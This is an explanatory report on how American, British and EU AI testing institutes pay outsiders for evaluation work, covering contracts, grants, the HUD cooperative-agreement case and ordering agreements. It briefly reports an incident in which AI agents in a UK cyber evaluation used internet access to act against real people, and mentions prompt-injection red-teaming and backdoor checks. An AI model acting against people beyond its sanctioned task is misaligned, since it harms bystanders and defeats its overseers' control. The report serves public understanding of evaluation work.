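# How governments contract for AI evaluation work, and whether they can do it fast enough

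## What testing institutes buy from outsiders, and the stages of an award

Several governments run public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, often before the developer releases the model. They do this with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation may be a set of exam questions, a simulated computer network to break into, or a study of whether people do a task better with the model than without it. The testing bodies write and run many evaluations themselves, but they also need help from universities, companies, non-profits and individual experts. To pay them, a government has to use a legal instrument, such as a contract, a grant or a research agreement, each with its own steps and speed. Speed matters because an award of public money can take months, while developers release new models weeks apart.

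### The three institutes

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a research unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced a plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Carvao, 2025), and NIST told its staff and partners of the plan that month (NIST, 2025). It took its present name in autumn 2026, when the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI under a presidential order (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). Its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattack, biology and chemical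 weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). It also checks foreign models for backdoors. It has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). On 30 September 2026 all six of its teams were closed to applicants (NIST, *Careers at CAISSI*). The center therefore needs outsiders for skills it cannot currently hire, but any payment to them must come from the same small budget.

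The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its stated mission is to keep rapid advances in AI from taking the country by surprise. To do this, it evaluates the most capable models and researches risks and ways to reduce them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. UK AISI does not ask for that power, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any wish to mandate requirements for developers. UK AISI has more money than CAISSI and has recruited well despite paying less than private firms. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching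 its technical staff, and using outside suppliers is one way to reduce their workload.

In the European Union, the tester is also the regulator. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of cyberattack, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that it can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office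 sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is too few to cover cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control in depth for every large developer that sells in Europe, so the Office has the clearest case for outside help of the three.

### What outsiders supply

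The purchases fall into six kinds. The examples are simplified, but they match work that the institutes describe.

- Question sets and grading rubrics. A biologist writes 200 questions about laboratory work with a pathogen, and for each one a list of the points that earn marks. A set loses its value if it leaks, because a developer may then train on it, deliberately or not. NIST's own AI Technology Evaluation platform grades models on what Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, calls exclusive data.
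- Agent tasks with human baselines. An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps. A supplier builds a copy of a company network with a hidden flaw, sets the agent to find it, and times human professionals on the same job. Without the human times, nobody knows whether an agent that took three hours did well.
- Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model the way a hostile user would. A contractor plants instructions in a web page and checks whether an agent that reads the page obeys them.
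- Uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people. The supplier assigns volunteers at random to work with or without the model and compares the results. CAISSI runs such studies on productivity, and the same design can measure help towards something dangerous.
- Model hosting, meaning the computers and the sealed-off network on which a test runs. A cloud company might supply machines with no route to the open internet.
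- Standing advice. A chemist on a daily rate reads a model's answer and says whether the procedure would work in a real laboratory.

Evaluations depend heavily on secure hosting, as UK AISI learned in 2026. In August it reported that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, and by 1 October it could resume most evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

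The six kinds differ in when they need the model. Experts can write questions, build agent tasks and time human professionals months before a new model exists. Red-teamers and uplift researchers cannot start their main work until they have it. Advisers have nothing to read until the test has run, and the institute then wants their opinion within days. A slow contract therefore does much more harm to red-teaming than to question writing.

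### How the institutes get the models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. To test a model that isn't open-weight, a testing body needs the developer's consent or a legal power.

The US center tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These build on earlier partnerships, since renegotiated, and cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, since evaluators can learn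 little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. These arrangements narrow the choice of contractors, who will have to accept strict confidentiality to handle an unreleased model with its safeguards off and will need a security clearance to work in a classified setting.

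The access window is the period in which a testing body can examine a model before its public release. NIST's announcement does not give its length. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 sets a limit for a separate voluntary scheme, which covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners", according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Those partners get the model before the public does, so the government may have access somewhat more than a month before public release. The order also rules out reading the scheme as a licensing requirement. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*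 (2026). It is hard to know from outside how the 30 days work in practice, because the administration finalized the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

Consent can also lapse. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The gap lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, which would use up more than half of a 30-day window. The AI Office is less exposed because it can demand access and evaluate a model before release (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

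### The stages of an award

An ordinary public purchase goes through much the same stages in all three places. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the official award notice for one British purchase, shows several of them. In July 2025 DSIT hired Rethink Priorities UK, a small research organisation, to help UK AISI evaluate the cyber and autonomous capabilities of AI models.

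A purchase begins when staff write down what they want, why, by when and at what cost, which protects the budget from purchases that nobody can justify. This is hard when the model to be tested does not exist yet. The buyer then does market research to find out who could do the work and what they charge, so that the specification does not fit only one firm, or none. DSIT's estimate was £2.5 million. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose shortening this stage by having the UK's accreditation service certify evaluation firms against requirements that UK AISI helps to set, which would give buyers a ready list.

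The buyer then publishes a notice, which gives every qualified supplier a chance to compete and lets the public see what the government wants. Suppliers send questions, and the buyer shares the answers with all of them so that no bidder knows more than another. Sometimes a question exposes a mistake, and the buyer has to amend the documents and perhaps extend the deadline. All bids are due by the same deadline, so that a late bidder can't take advantage of what others have offered. DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations.

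Scoring protects bidders from favouritism, because the panel has to apply criteria that it fixed beforehand. DSIT gave quality 70 points out of 100, price 20 and social value 10 (social value is the wider benefit to the community). To see what these weights do, take two imaginary bids with equal social value. Bid A has a quality mark of 80% and costs £2.5 million. Bid B has 70% and costs £2 million. Under a common formula, the cheapest bid gets all the price points and the others get a share in proportion:

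- Bid A: 0.70 × 80 + 20 × (2.0 / 2.5) = 56 + 16 = 72
- Bid B: 0.70 × 70 + 20 = 49 + 20 = 69

Bid A wins even though it costs a quarter more. That seems right for evaluation work, because a test that measures the wrong thing is useless even if it is cheap.

Next, finance staff confirm that the money exists, lawyers check the terms, and for this kind of work security staff may vet the people involved. Each approval guards against a different mistake, and each can be delayed. The award then fixes both sides' obligations and, once published, lets outsiders see who got the money. DSIT and Rethink Priorities concluded their contract on 1 July 2025, and DSIT published the notice two days later. The final value was £5 million, double the first estimate, and DSIT did not explain the increase in the notice.

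Losing bidders need a chance to object while the result can still change. In Britain and the EU, the buyer normally waits for a short fixed period, called a standstill, between telling bidders the result and signing the contract. In the United States, a loser can file a protest, which may halt the work while a reviewer decides. After that, under some agreements, no work starts until the buyer places a first order, which ties each payment to a defined job. When the work is delivered, the institute checks it before accepting it, which is its last protection against paying for a bad test.

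DSIT made its purchase as a call-off, a single purchase from an existing government list of suppliers, so it did not have to publish a call for competition first. It still received 18 bids. The award notice gives an end date but no start date, so readers cannot work out from it how long the purchase took.

Lead time is the time from the first public notice of a purchase to the award, so it excludes the preparation before the notice and everything after the award. A figure for it means little without both dates. For agreements that cover many jobs, two other measures are more useful: setup time, which the parties spend once to put the agreement in place, and order time, which they spend on each piece of work ordered under it.

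Suppose an institute needs 180 days to set up a red-teaming agreement, 10 days to place each order, and 15 days for the red-teaming. The first job ends on day 205. Each later job takes 25 days, which fits inside a 30-day access window. The agreement can't help with a model whose window closes during setup, but it works for every model after that if the contractor has people available.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, into the testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 as independent assessors. It grants that an extra assessor adds time but calls the delay manageable, because these centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That is a good answer on setup time, but it does not settle order time, since each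 new model would still need its own instructions, staff and access.

The main instruments compare as follows. The entries give the usual position, and most have exceptions.

| Instrument | Who pays whom | Is competition required? | Who controls the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Government pays supplier | Yes, as a rule | Government |
| Basic ordering agreement (US) | Nobody, until an order | For the orders, as a rule | Government, order by order |
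| Call-off or task order | Government pays supplier | Usually, among suppliers already admitted | Government |
| Direct award | Government pays supplier | No, but the buyer must justify it | Government |
| Grant | Government pays recipient | Usual, not always required | Recipient |
| Cooperative agreement (US) | Government pays recipient | Usual, not always required | Recipient, with a substantial agency part |
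| Other transaction (US) | Usually government pays partner | Depends on the statute | Whatever the parties negotiate |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (US) | Government pays partner nothing | No | Both, under a joint plan |
| Memorandum | Usually nobody | No | Each side, for its own part |
| Prize | Government pays winners | Yes, the contest itself | Entrants, within the rules |

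## Contract, grant or cooperative agreement: how the law decides

The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 requires an American agency to choose between a contract, a grant and a cooperative agreement based on what it mainly wants from the deal, even if another instrument would get money out faster. This matters to a testing center because the slow competition rules apply to contracts, so agencies are always tempted to call a purchase a grant.

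### The principal-purpose test

The agency first identifies the agreement's principal purpose. If it mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use, it must use a procurement contract. If it mainly wants to give the recipient something of value, usually money, to carry out a public purpose authorized by law, the agreement counts as assistance. For assistance, the agency uses a grant if it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work (*31 USC 6304*) and a cooperative agreement if it does (*31 USC 6305*).

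The order of the steps matters because an agency that wants a product for its own use is making a purchase, and working with the supplier every day can't turn that purchase into a cooperative agreement. The public purpose also needs a basis in law. NIST's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs* (2024), the notice inviting applications for that year's research grants, covers 13 programs and gives the statutory authority for each. NIST also warned applicants in the notice that a grant or cooperative agreement is the wrong way to obtain products or services that mainly benefit the government.

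Contracts, unlike grants and cooperative agreements, are subject to the Competition in Contracting Act and the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide rulebook for purchases. Losing bidders therefore have a reason to argue that a cooperative agreement is really a contract, and the best-known case began with that argument.

### The housing case

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) pays rent subsidies to private landlords who house poor tenants. In the late 1990s it was cutting its staff, so it began to pay state and local housing agencies to administer its agreements with the landlords. HUD reopened the competition for this work in 2011, and the results led to 66 protests at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress that hears complaints about federal purchases. HUD withdrew the disputed awards. In March 2012 it announced a new competition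 for the same work, this time calling the agreements cooperative agreements. It also decided to reject out-of-state applicants whenever a qualified in-state one applied. Several agencies that had won work in other states in 2011 protested again.

The GAO agreed with the protesters that HUD was buying a service. HUD disregarded the GAO's recommendation, which agencies very rarely do. The protesters counted 5,703 GAO decisions on the merits of protests between 1997 and 2012, of which 1,099 went in the protester's favor, and found only ten in which the agency had disregarded the recommendation. HUD initially won in court. In *CMS Contract Management Services v. The United States* (2013), the Court of Federal Claims reasoned that HUD had enlisted the states in a public program, and that the money it saved by doing so did not turn the program into a purchase.

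The appeals court reversed this in March 2014. In *CMS Contract Management Services v. Massachusetts Housing Finance Agency*, Chief Judge Rader (2014) looked at what the housing agencies received. The subsidies passed through their accounts, but the agencies had no right to the money and had to return any surplus, with interest. HUD already owed the subsidies to the owners. The agencies also earned a fee, but it appeared only to cover the cost of doing HUD's administrative work. So HUD had given them nothing of value in the statute's sense. They were intermediaries, and the proper instrument for an intermediary is a contract, even though its services benefit other people.

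HUD's own documents badly weakened its case. HUD had told Congress that it planned to "procure the services of contract administrators" and free its staff for other duties, and it had promised to judge proposals by their overall value to the department. Rader quoted these statements as evidence of HUD's real purpose.

In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2015), the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that the appeals court had misread the act and misunderstood the courts' role in applying it, and that the ruling threatened grants and cooperative agreements in many other fields. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 20 April 2015 without giving reasons. Inside Government Contracts' *Supreme Court's Denial of Cert Means Questionable Future for Certain Cooperative Agreements* (2015) called the reach of the ruling unclear.

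The line between a contract and a grant or cooperative agreement is still somewhat unclear. In January 2016 the same appeals court ruled for the government in *Hymas v. United States*, about agreements that let farmers grow crops on wildlife refuges in exchange for leaving a share for the animals. Feldesman's *Important Decision Issued On Challenges to Financial Assistance Awards*, by a law firm that advises grant recipients, suggested that the decision might discourage further challenges. Most of the successful challenges had concerned intermediaries. AI evaluation can resemble HUD's administrative work much more than farming on a refuge, since a testing center that hires outsiders to test a model is paying for work it would otherwise do itself.

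### Three cases for a testing center

Suppose CAISI asks a university for a test suite of 300 questions about dangerous pathogens, keeps them secret and uses them on every new model. The agreement is a contract because CAISI gets the questions and nobody else can use them. It makes no difference that the university is a charity, or that the public is safer if the tests work.

Suppose a university proposes to study how to detect whether a model has memorized test answers, and plans to publish its methods and code. CAISI will learn from the work, but so will developers, foreign institutes and other universities. The money mainly supports research that Congress has authorized NIST to support, so the award is assistance. It is a grant if the university works alone, and a cooperative agreement if NIST's scientists expect to design and run experiments with the university.

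A center that does both research and testing is much harder to classify. Suppose it costs $3 million a year, publishes research on evaluation methods, and keeps a team ready to test models when CAISI calls. The act sets no percentage at which research becomes a service. A useful check is whether the agency would still pay for one half without the other. If CAISI would fund the research without the team on call, the principal purpose is probably support. If it wants the team, and the research is there mostly to keep the team's skills current, CAISI is buying a service. The budget is evidence, and so is any clause that lets the agency choose the tests and the dates.

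CAISSI's staff shortage makes this worse, because if it explained honestly why it needs an outside center, it would say that its own staff can't do all the work, as HUD did. The safest course is to split the center's work, using a grant for the open research and a contract for the on-demand tests. That requires two awards, and the contract has to go through the procurement rules that the grant avoids.

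Choosing the wrong instrument can lead to a dispute that lasts years. HUD published the contested notice on 9 March 2012, and the Supreme Court ended the dispute on 20 April 2015, just over three years later. HUD lost and had to treat the work as a purchase. A dispute half as long would outlast several generations of AI models. The opposite mistake, using a contract for what is really support, is less likely to end in court, but it subjects a research group to purchasing rules that serve no purpose there.

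### How NIST awards a grant

NIST's 2024 notice illustrates the usual steps. NIST published it on 4 March and accepted applications on a rolling basis, but only those submitted by 1 May were sure to be considered for that fiscal year's money. The notice was open to universities, companies, nonprofits and foreign organizations but not to individuals, so a chemist who advises at a daily rate would have needed another instrument. Applicants also had to register in a federal database, which normally takes three to five business days but can take more than three weeks.

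The main document was a project narrative of up to 25 pages. NIST did not accept short preliminary proposals, so applicants had to write the full narrative before they knew whether the agency was interested. They also submitted a budget, in which NIST did not allow a fee, the usual source of a contractor's profit. They did not have to contribute their own money.

At least three experts then read each eligible application and scored it independently. In the program for NIST's laboratories as a whole, they could give up to 35 points out of 100 for the proposal's logic, originality and fit with the program, 25 for technical merit, 20 for staff and facilities, and 20 for the budget. The scores were advisory, and a NIST official made the selection after also considering the program's aims and the money available. NIST could ask the selected applicants to cut costs or change their objectives, and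 it checked their finances and past performance before a grants officer gave final approval.

NIST expected to make awards about 90 business days (18 weeks) after the review ended, not counting the review itself. Unsuccessful applicants could ask for an explanation within ten business days.

After the award, the recipient reports on its finances and progress twice a year, for periods ending 31 March and 30 September. NIST usually commits only the first year of a project's money and has no duty to commit more. Recipients that spend $750,000 or more of federal money in a year need an audit. A study with human subjects, such as an uplift study, also needs an ethics board's approval, and researchers may not begin the work with human subjects until the grants officer agrees in writing, which adds another wait after the award.

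### The 2025 order on grant oversight

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an order, printed in the Federal Register as *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), that adds political review to this process for both grants and cooperative agreements. A senior appointee, usually a political appointee, or their delegate must approve each notice before publication. Before an award is made, the grant panel or program staff must discuss the applications with an appointee or delegate, who must use independent judgment and may not routinely defer to the experts. Agencies must also check whether another agency has already covered the subject. The order sets no time limit for these steps, so they can only lengthen the wait, but the length of the delay will depend on the agency.

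Appointees must also prefer institutions with lower overhead charges, other things being equal, and must spread awards among many recipients rather than "a select group of repeat players." Spreading awards suits AI evaluation poorly because few groups can build a realistic cyber range or run a large uplift study, and an institute will often want to work again with a group that did its last job well.

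The change to termination may matter more. The order directs agencies to add a clause to future grants, and to existing ones where the law allows, that lets the government end an award immediately for its own convenience, including when the award no longer advances the agency's priorities. *Grant Slam* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets this as an effective concession that most existing agreements did not allow termination on such grounds. NIST grantees always risked losing their funding after the first year. Under the new clause they can lose it in the middle of an experiment, and a university that has hired three researchers because of the grant has to find their salaries elsewhere.

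On 29 May 2026, the White House budget office and 41 agencies proposed a full rewrite of the general grant rules that would incorporate the order. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) summarizes the proposal, which would replace the existing guidance with a joint regulation, according to the Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026). An agency could end an award that did not serve its priorities "as they exist at the time of the termination," as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. It could also suspend any award for up to 90 days if it thought this was in its own interest, according to Akin Gump's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes*. A 90-day suspension would cover three 30-day access windows.

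Universities asked the government to withdraw the proposal. Singh (2026), in *US schools, research advocates urge withdrawal of proposed rule on federal grants*, reported that the American Hospital Association believed it would also abolish existing appeals. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reports that the proposal drew almost half a million responses and that opponents threatened to sue. Congress then froze the rewrite in the stopgap budget that the president signed on 2 September. The freeze lasts until 11 December 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). It delays the new regulation but leaves the 2025 order in force.

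### NIST's awards for AI measurement

On 24 September 2024 NIST announced $6 million for Carnegie Mellon University to set up a joint center for research on testing and evaluating AI. NIST called the award a grant, and HigherGov's award record, *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center*, lists it as a "project grant" for the two years from 1 October 2024. But a joint center with the agency, especially one with "cooperative research center" in its name, would normally suggest a cooperative agreement. Outsiders can therefore infer little from the label about how closely NIST's staff took part.

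The planned work was a borderline case between support and purchase. It included new measures of robustness, a classification of threats to language models, and a suite of attacks for testing new models. By itself, the attack suite sounds like something a testing center would buy. But the rest of the plan looks more like support, because the university was to develop methods and best practices for government, industry, academia and the public. If NIST had asked for a secret attack suite for its own use, it should have used a contract for that part.

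The money came through the research grant programs described above, but the record does not include the year of the notice. If it was the notice of 4 March 2024, the announcement came 204 days later, and 146 days after the 1 May deadline. If NIST then took the 18 weeks it expected to need after review, only about 20 days were left for the review itself.

Most of NIST's research grants are far smaller. *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs FY24 Financial Assistance Awards*, a list from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, includes $34,192 for the University at Buffalo to evaluate deepfake detection and $45,000 for Drexel University to build datasets and benchmarks for detecting synthetic media. For awards this small, a full contract competition could easily cost more in staff time than the work itself.

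The largest recent award is harder to classify. On 22 December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for two AI centers with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government. One center works on manufacturing and the other on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack. MITRE (2025) said it would operate both. NIST's announcement describes an "award" and an "agreement" without naming the legal instrument, and it mentions no public call, so the lead time can't be worked out.

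An outside observer can't settle the matter with the principal-purpose test either. The manufacturing center is meant to help American companies, which points to assistance. But NIST tied the work to MITRE's role as an operator of federal research centers, and agencies ordinarily pay for such centers through contracts. For an institute in its Manufacturing USA program, NIST avoided the choice by planning to use an "other transaction", which is neither a contract nor a form of assistance.

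### Grants in Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU both separate buying from supporting, but neither uses the American three-way division. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 covers contracts to supply goods, services or works to a public body for payment or something else of value. A grant normally falls outside the Act because the department supports the recipient's own project and gets no service in return. As in America, the label does not decide which rules apply. If DSIT paid a university to deliver a named test by a fixed date for UK AISI's use, a court could treat the "grant" as a contract. Britain's subsidy rules may also apply when the recipient is a business.

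UK AISI has used grants mainly for research that it does not need by a particular date. On 15 October 2024, it and two public research funders opened applications for its Systemic Safety Grants, which support work on the risks that arise as AI spreads through society, such as fraud or failures in critical services. DSIT set aside £4 million for the first phase, out of a planned £8.5 million, and offered up to £200,000 per project. Applicants had until 26 November, and DSIT planned to pay the first grants in February 2025, about four months after applications opened.

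The Alignment Project is larger and more technical. UK AISI opened it on 30 July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control and acting as intended. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the developer Anthropic. The government announced the first 60 projects in February 2026, nearly seven months after the call opened, and by then the fund had grown to £27 million.

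| Award or program | Sum | Call | Award | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Carnegie Mellon center | $6 million | 4 March 2024, if under that year's notice | 24 September 2024 | 204 days |
| NIST, MITRE centers | $20 million | Not stated | 22 December 2025 | Unknown |
| UK AISI, Systemic Safety Grants | £4 million in first phase | 15 October 2024 | February 2025, as planned | About 4 months |
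| UK AISI, Alignment Project | £15 million at launch, later £27 million | 30 July 2025 | February 2026 | Nearly 7 months |

Under the EU's Financial Regulation, the European Commission uses a procurement contract to buy services and a grant to help fund a project that serves an EU policy. Grant recipients may not profit from the award and usually have to cover part of the cost from other sources. As a rule, the Commission has up to six months after the application deadline to tell applicants the result and another three to sign the agreements, so a grant that meets both time limits can still take nine months to sign.

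### What the funder gives up

Given these dates, grants are hard to defend as the fast option. Their advantage is that they reach people who might not take a government contract. A professor who studies how models memorize test answers may not want to become a contractor, with delivery dates, purchasing clauses and perhaps limits on what students can publish. A small nonprofit may not have a lawyer to read the contract. Grants let such people propose work that the institute would not have thought to specify, which is useful because researchers do not yet agree on how to measure many of the risks. Grant terms on who may use the results are also usually more favorable to researchers than contract terms.

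In return, the funder cannot demand a particular test on a particular date. Even under a cooperative agreement, NIST describes its involvement as collaboration on the "approved scope of work". If a developer offers a new model for 30 days and the university plans to spend that month writing up last year's results, NIST can ask for help but cannot order the work. Formal reports are too slow to help, since a result obtained on 2 October goes in the report for the period ending 31 March, which is due on 30 April, almost seven months later. Researchers who have a good working relationship with the agency will usually phone much sooner. If they don't, the agency's main sanction is to withhold the next year's money, and by then the public will have been using the model for months.

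## Agreements competed once and ordered from later

A testing center that needs a particular test by a particular date has to buy it, and the usual way to buy quickly is to have an agreement already in place. The buyer advertises, compares suppliers and settles the legal terms once, before the work is urgent. When a developer hands over a new model, the buyer writes a short description of the job and places an order.

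The time this saves depends on what the buyer left open. If the agreement fixes the liability clauses but not the supplier or the price, each order still needs its own competition. The American and British forms differ mainly on that point.

### What each form settles in advance

A US basic ordering agreement contains the clauses for future orders, a description of the work, and a method for pricing and issuing the orders. It is not a contract. The agency does not promise to buy anything, and the supplier can turn an order down. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a database entry for one of NIST's agreements, describes this type of agreement as a way to speed up later purchases when the agency does not yet know what it needs, how much, or at what price. A testing center often does not know these things in advance.

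The agency may not use the agreement to restrict competition, so it normally has to seek competing quotes for each order or justify going to one firm, much as it would without the agreement. The supplier also can't start until the two sides agree on a price, unless the order caps the price and either the agreement has a procedure for setting it quickly or the need is urgent. The agreement saves lawyers from drafting and negotiating the clauses again, which can take a long time when the work involves pathogens or an unreleased model.

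Under an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, the agency must buy a guaranteed minimum, and the supplier must deliver whatever the agency orders within the contract's scope, up to a maximum. If a center signs one with four firms, guarantees each of them $50,000 and sets a maximum of $8 million, it commits to spending $200,000. In return, none of the four may refuse a red-teaming order to take a better-paid job.

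When several firms hold such a contract, the agency must give all of them a "fair opportunity" to compete for every order except the very smallest. It can skip this step if the need is too urgent, only one firm can do the work, the order logically follows from an earlier one, or the agency has to meet a guaranteed minimum. Congress has also limited protests. At a civilian agency, a losing firm can challenge an order only if it is worth more than $10 million or goes beyond the contract's scope, period or maximum value. NIST uses contracts of this kind for other work. HigherGov's *Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) Hardware Representation* (2026) records a cybersecurity order of up to $1.8 million that NIST placed in February 2026 after two firms bid. At that value, the losing firm could not have protested merely because it thought NIST had scored the bids badly. These limits on protests don't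 apply to orders under a basic ordering agreement, because the agreement is not a contract and each order counts as a new contract.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which contains these rules, to keep mainly what statutes require. Agencies began using the new text before the formal rulemaking was complete. The rewrite can't remove fair opportunity or the limits on protests, because they come from statutes. The guaranteed minimum is also fairly safe, because the contract wouldn't be binding without some promise from the government. Basic ordering agreements are based on the regulation, so the government could change their rules without Congress passing a law.

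In Britain, a framework sets the terms for later contracts with one or more suppliers. An ordinary framework keeps the same suppliers throughout its life, usually up to four years. A dynamic purchasing system is a list that any qualified supplier can join at any time. For each contract, the buyer invites the suppliers in the relevant category to bid. Under the 2015 regulations, the list's operator normally has ten working days to decide on an application, and bidders get at least ten days to prepare an offer. The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, replaced these lists with similar "dynamic markets", but existing lists continue under the old rules.

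| Form | What the buyer promises | What is ready in advance | What each order still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ordering agreement (US) | Nothing | Clauses, type of work, pricing method | Competition as for a new purchase, as a rule, and the supplier's consent |
| Indefinite-delivery contract (US) | A minimum purchase | Clauses, scope, maximum, often prices | Fair opportunity for every holder, with exceptions |
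| Framework (UK) | Usually nothing | Suppliers, clauses, often top prices | A small competition, or a direct choice where the framework allows it |
| Dynamic purchasing system (UK) | Nothing | Entry conditions, standard terms | A competition among admitted suppliers |

### NIST's agreements for chemical and biological evaluations

In spring 2025 the US center, then still called the US AI Safety Institute, looked for firms that could write chemical and biological evaluations on request. NIST announced the plan on 2 April and expected to upload the full request for quotations about a week later, but didn't do so until 22 April, according to its *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). The competition was open to everyone and used simplified procedures, a lighter set of rules for commercial services. NIST warned bidders that it still lacked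 some spending approvals and might have to cancel.

Bidders sent at least 19 questions. NIST answered them in three amendments, one of which revised an answer in an earlier one. A fourth amendment, on 29 May, changed the description of the work and the instructions to bidders. NIST moved the deadline from the original 9 May to 17 June, which gave bidders 56 days to prepare their quotes, 39 more than it first allowed.

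On 14 August NIST made agreements with five organizations:

- Battelle Memorial Institute, a large nonprofit research contractor
- Deloitte Consulting
- Frontier Design Group, a small firm near Washington
- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts
- Signature Science, a Texas consultancy

The lead time was 134 days from the first notice on 2 April to the award on 14 August, or 114 days from the upload on 22 April. Bidding took 56 of those 114 days, and review and approval took the other 58. If NIST had kept the 9 May deadline and the review had taken just as long, it would have finished in early July. The extra bidding time alone was longer than a 30-day access window. It may still have been worthwhile, because a bad description of the work would have affected every later order.

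The mix of suppliers is sensible for a center that doesn't know what it will need. Signature Science (2025) offers red-teaming by specialists in chemical and biological threats, and laboratory uplift studies. SecureBio is better known for sets of difficult questions. With both on the list, the center can order questions early and red-teaming once it has the model.

The first known order went to SecureBio on 17 October 2025, for $331,800, according to Federal Compass. That was 64 days after the award and 178 days after the upload. The 64 days don't show how long the order took to arrange, because NIST hasn't published when it asked for the work. It may have spent two months arranging the order, or it may have needed nothing before October. Either way, the agreements produced no known paid work for almost six months after NIST announced the plan.

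The agreements are also small. NIST gave $3 million as the total ceiling. Federal Compass lists the full $3 million against SecureBio's agreement alone, so each firm might have its own ceiling, though NIST's wording makes a shared one more likely. A shared ceiling would cover about nine orders the size of SecureBio's order. If NIST used all four one-year options, those nine orders would have to last five years, which is fewer than two a year across all five suppliers. Separate ceilings would total $15 million, more than the center's entire annual budget.

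The first ordering period ended on 17 August 2026. NIST has not announced a second order or an extension, though either may exist, since the first order became known through a contract database rather than an announcement. Four of the five suppliers have no known orders, and with no guaranteed minimum they have little reason to keep a team free for the center.

### UK AISI's orders from a shared list

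DSIT has bought much of UK AISI's outside work through RM6200, a dynamic purchasing system for AI services that any British public body can use. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) records one early purchase, a £400,000 suite of automated chemistry and biology benchmarks, for which Deloitte beat three other bidders in July 2024.

An order from the list combines standard terms with terms specific to the job. In *Monitoring AI Adoption and Risks in Critical National Infrastructure* (2025), an order between DSIT and the research organisation RAND Europe, the definitions, insurance rules, liability limits and procedure for fixing poor work came from standard RM6200 documents. RAND could not add terms of its own. The specification, price, delivery dates and ownership of the results had to be settled in the order itself. DSIT set a maximum budget of £350,000, guaranteed no volume of work, and required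 RAND to answer queries within two working days. The order still cited the 2015 regulations, ten months after the new Act came into force.

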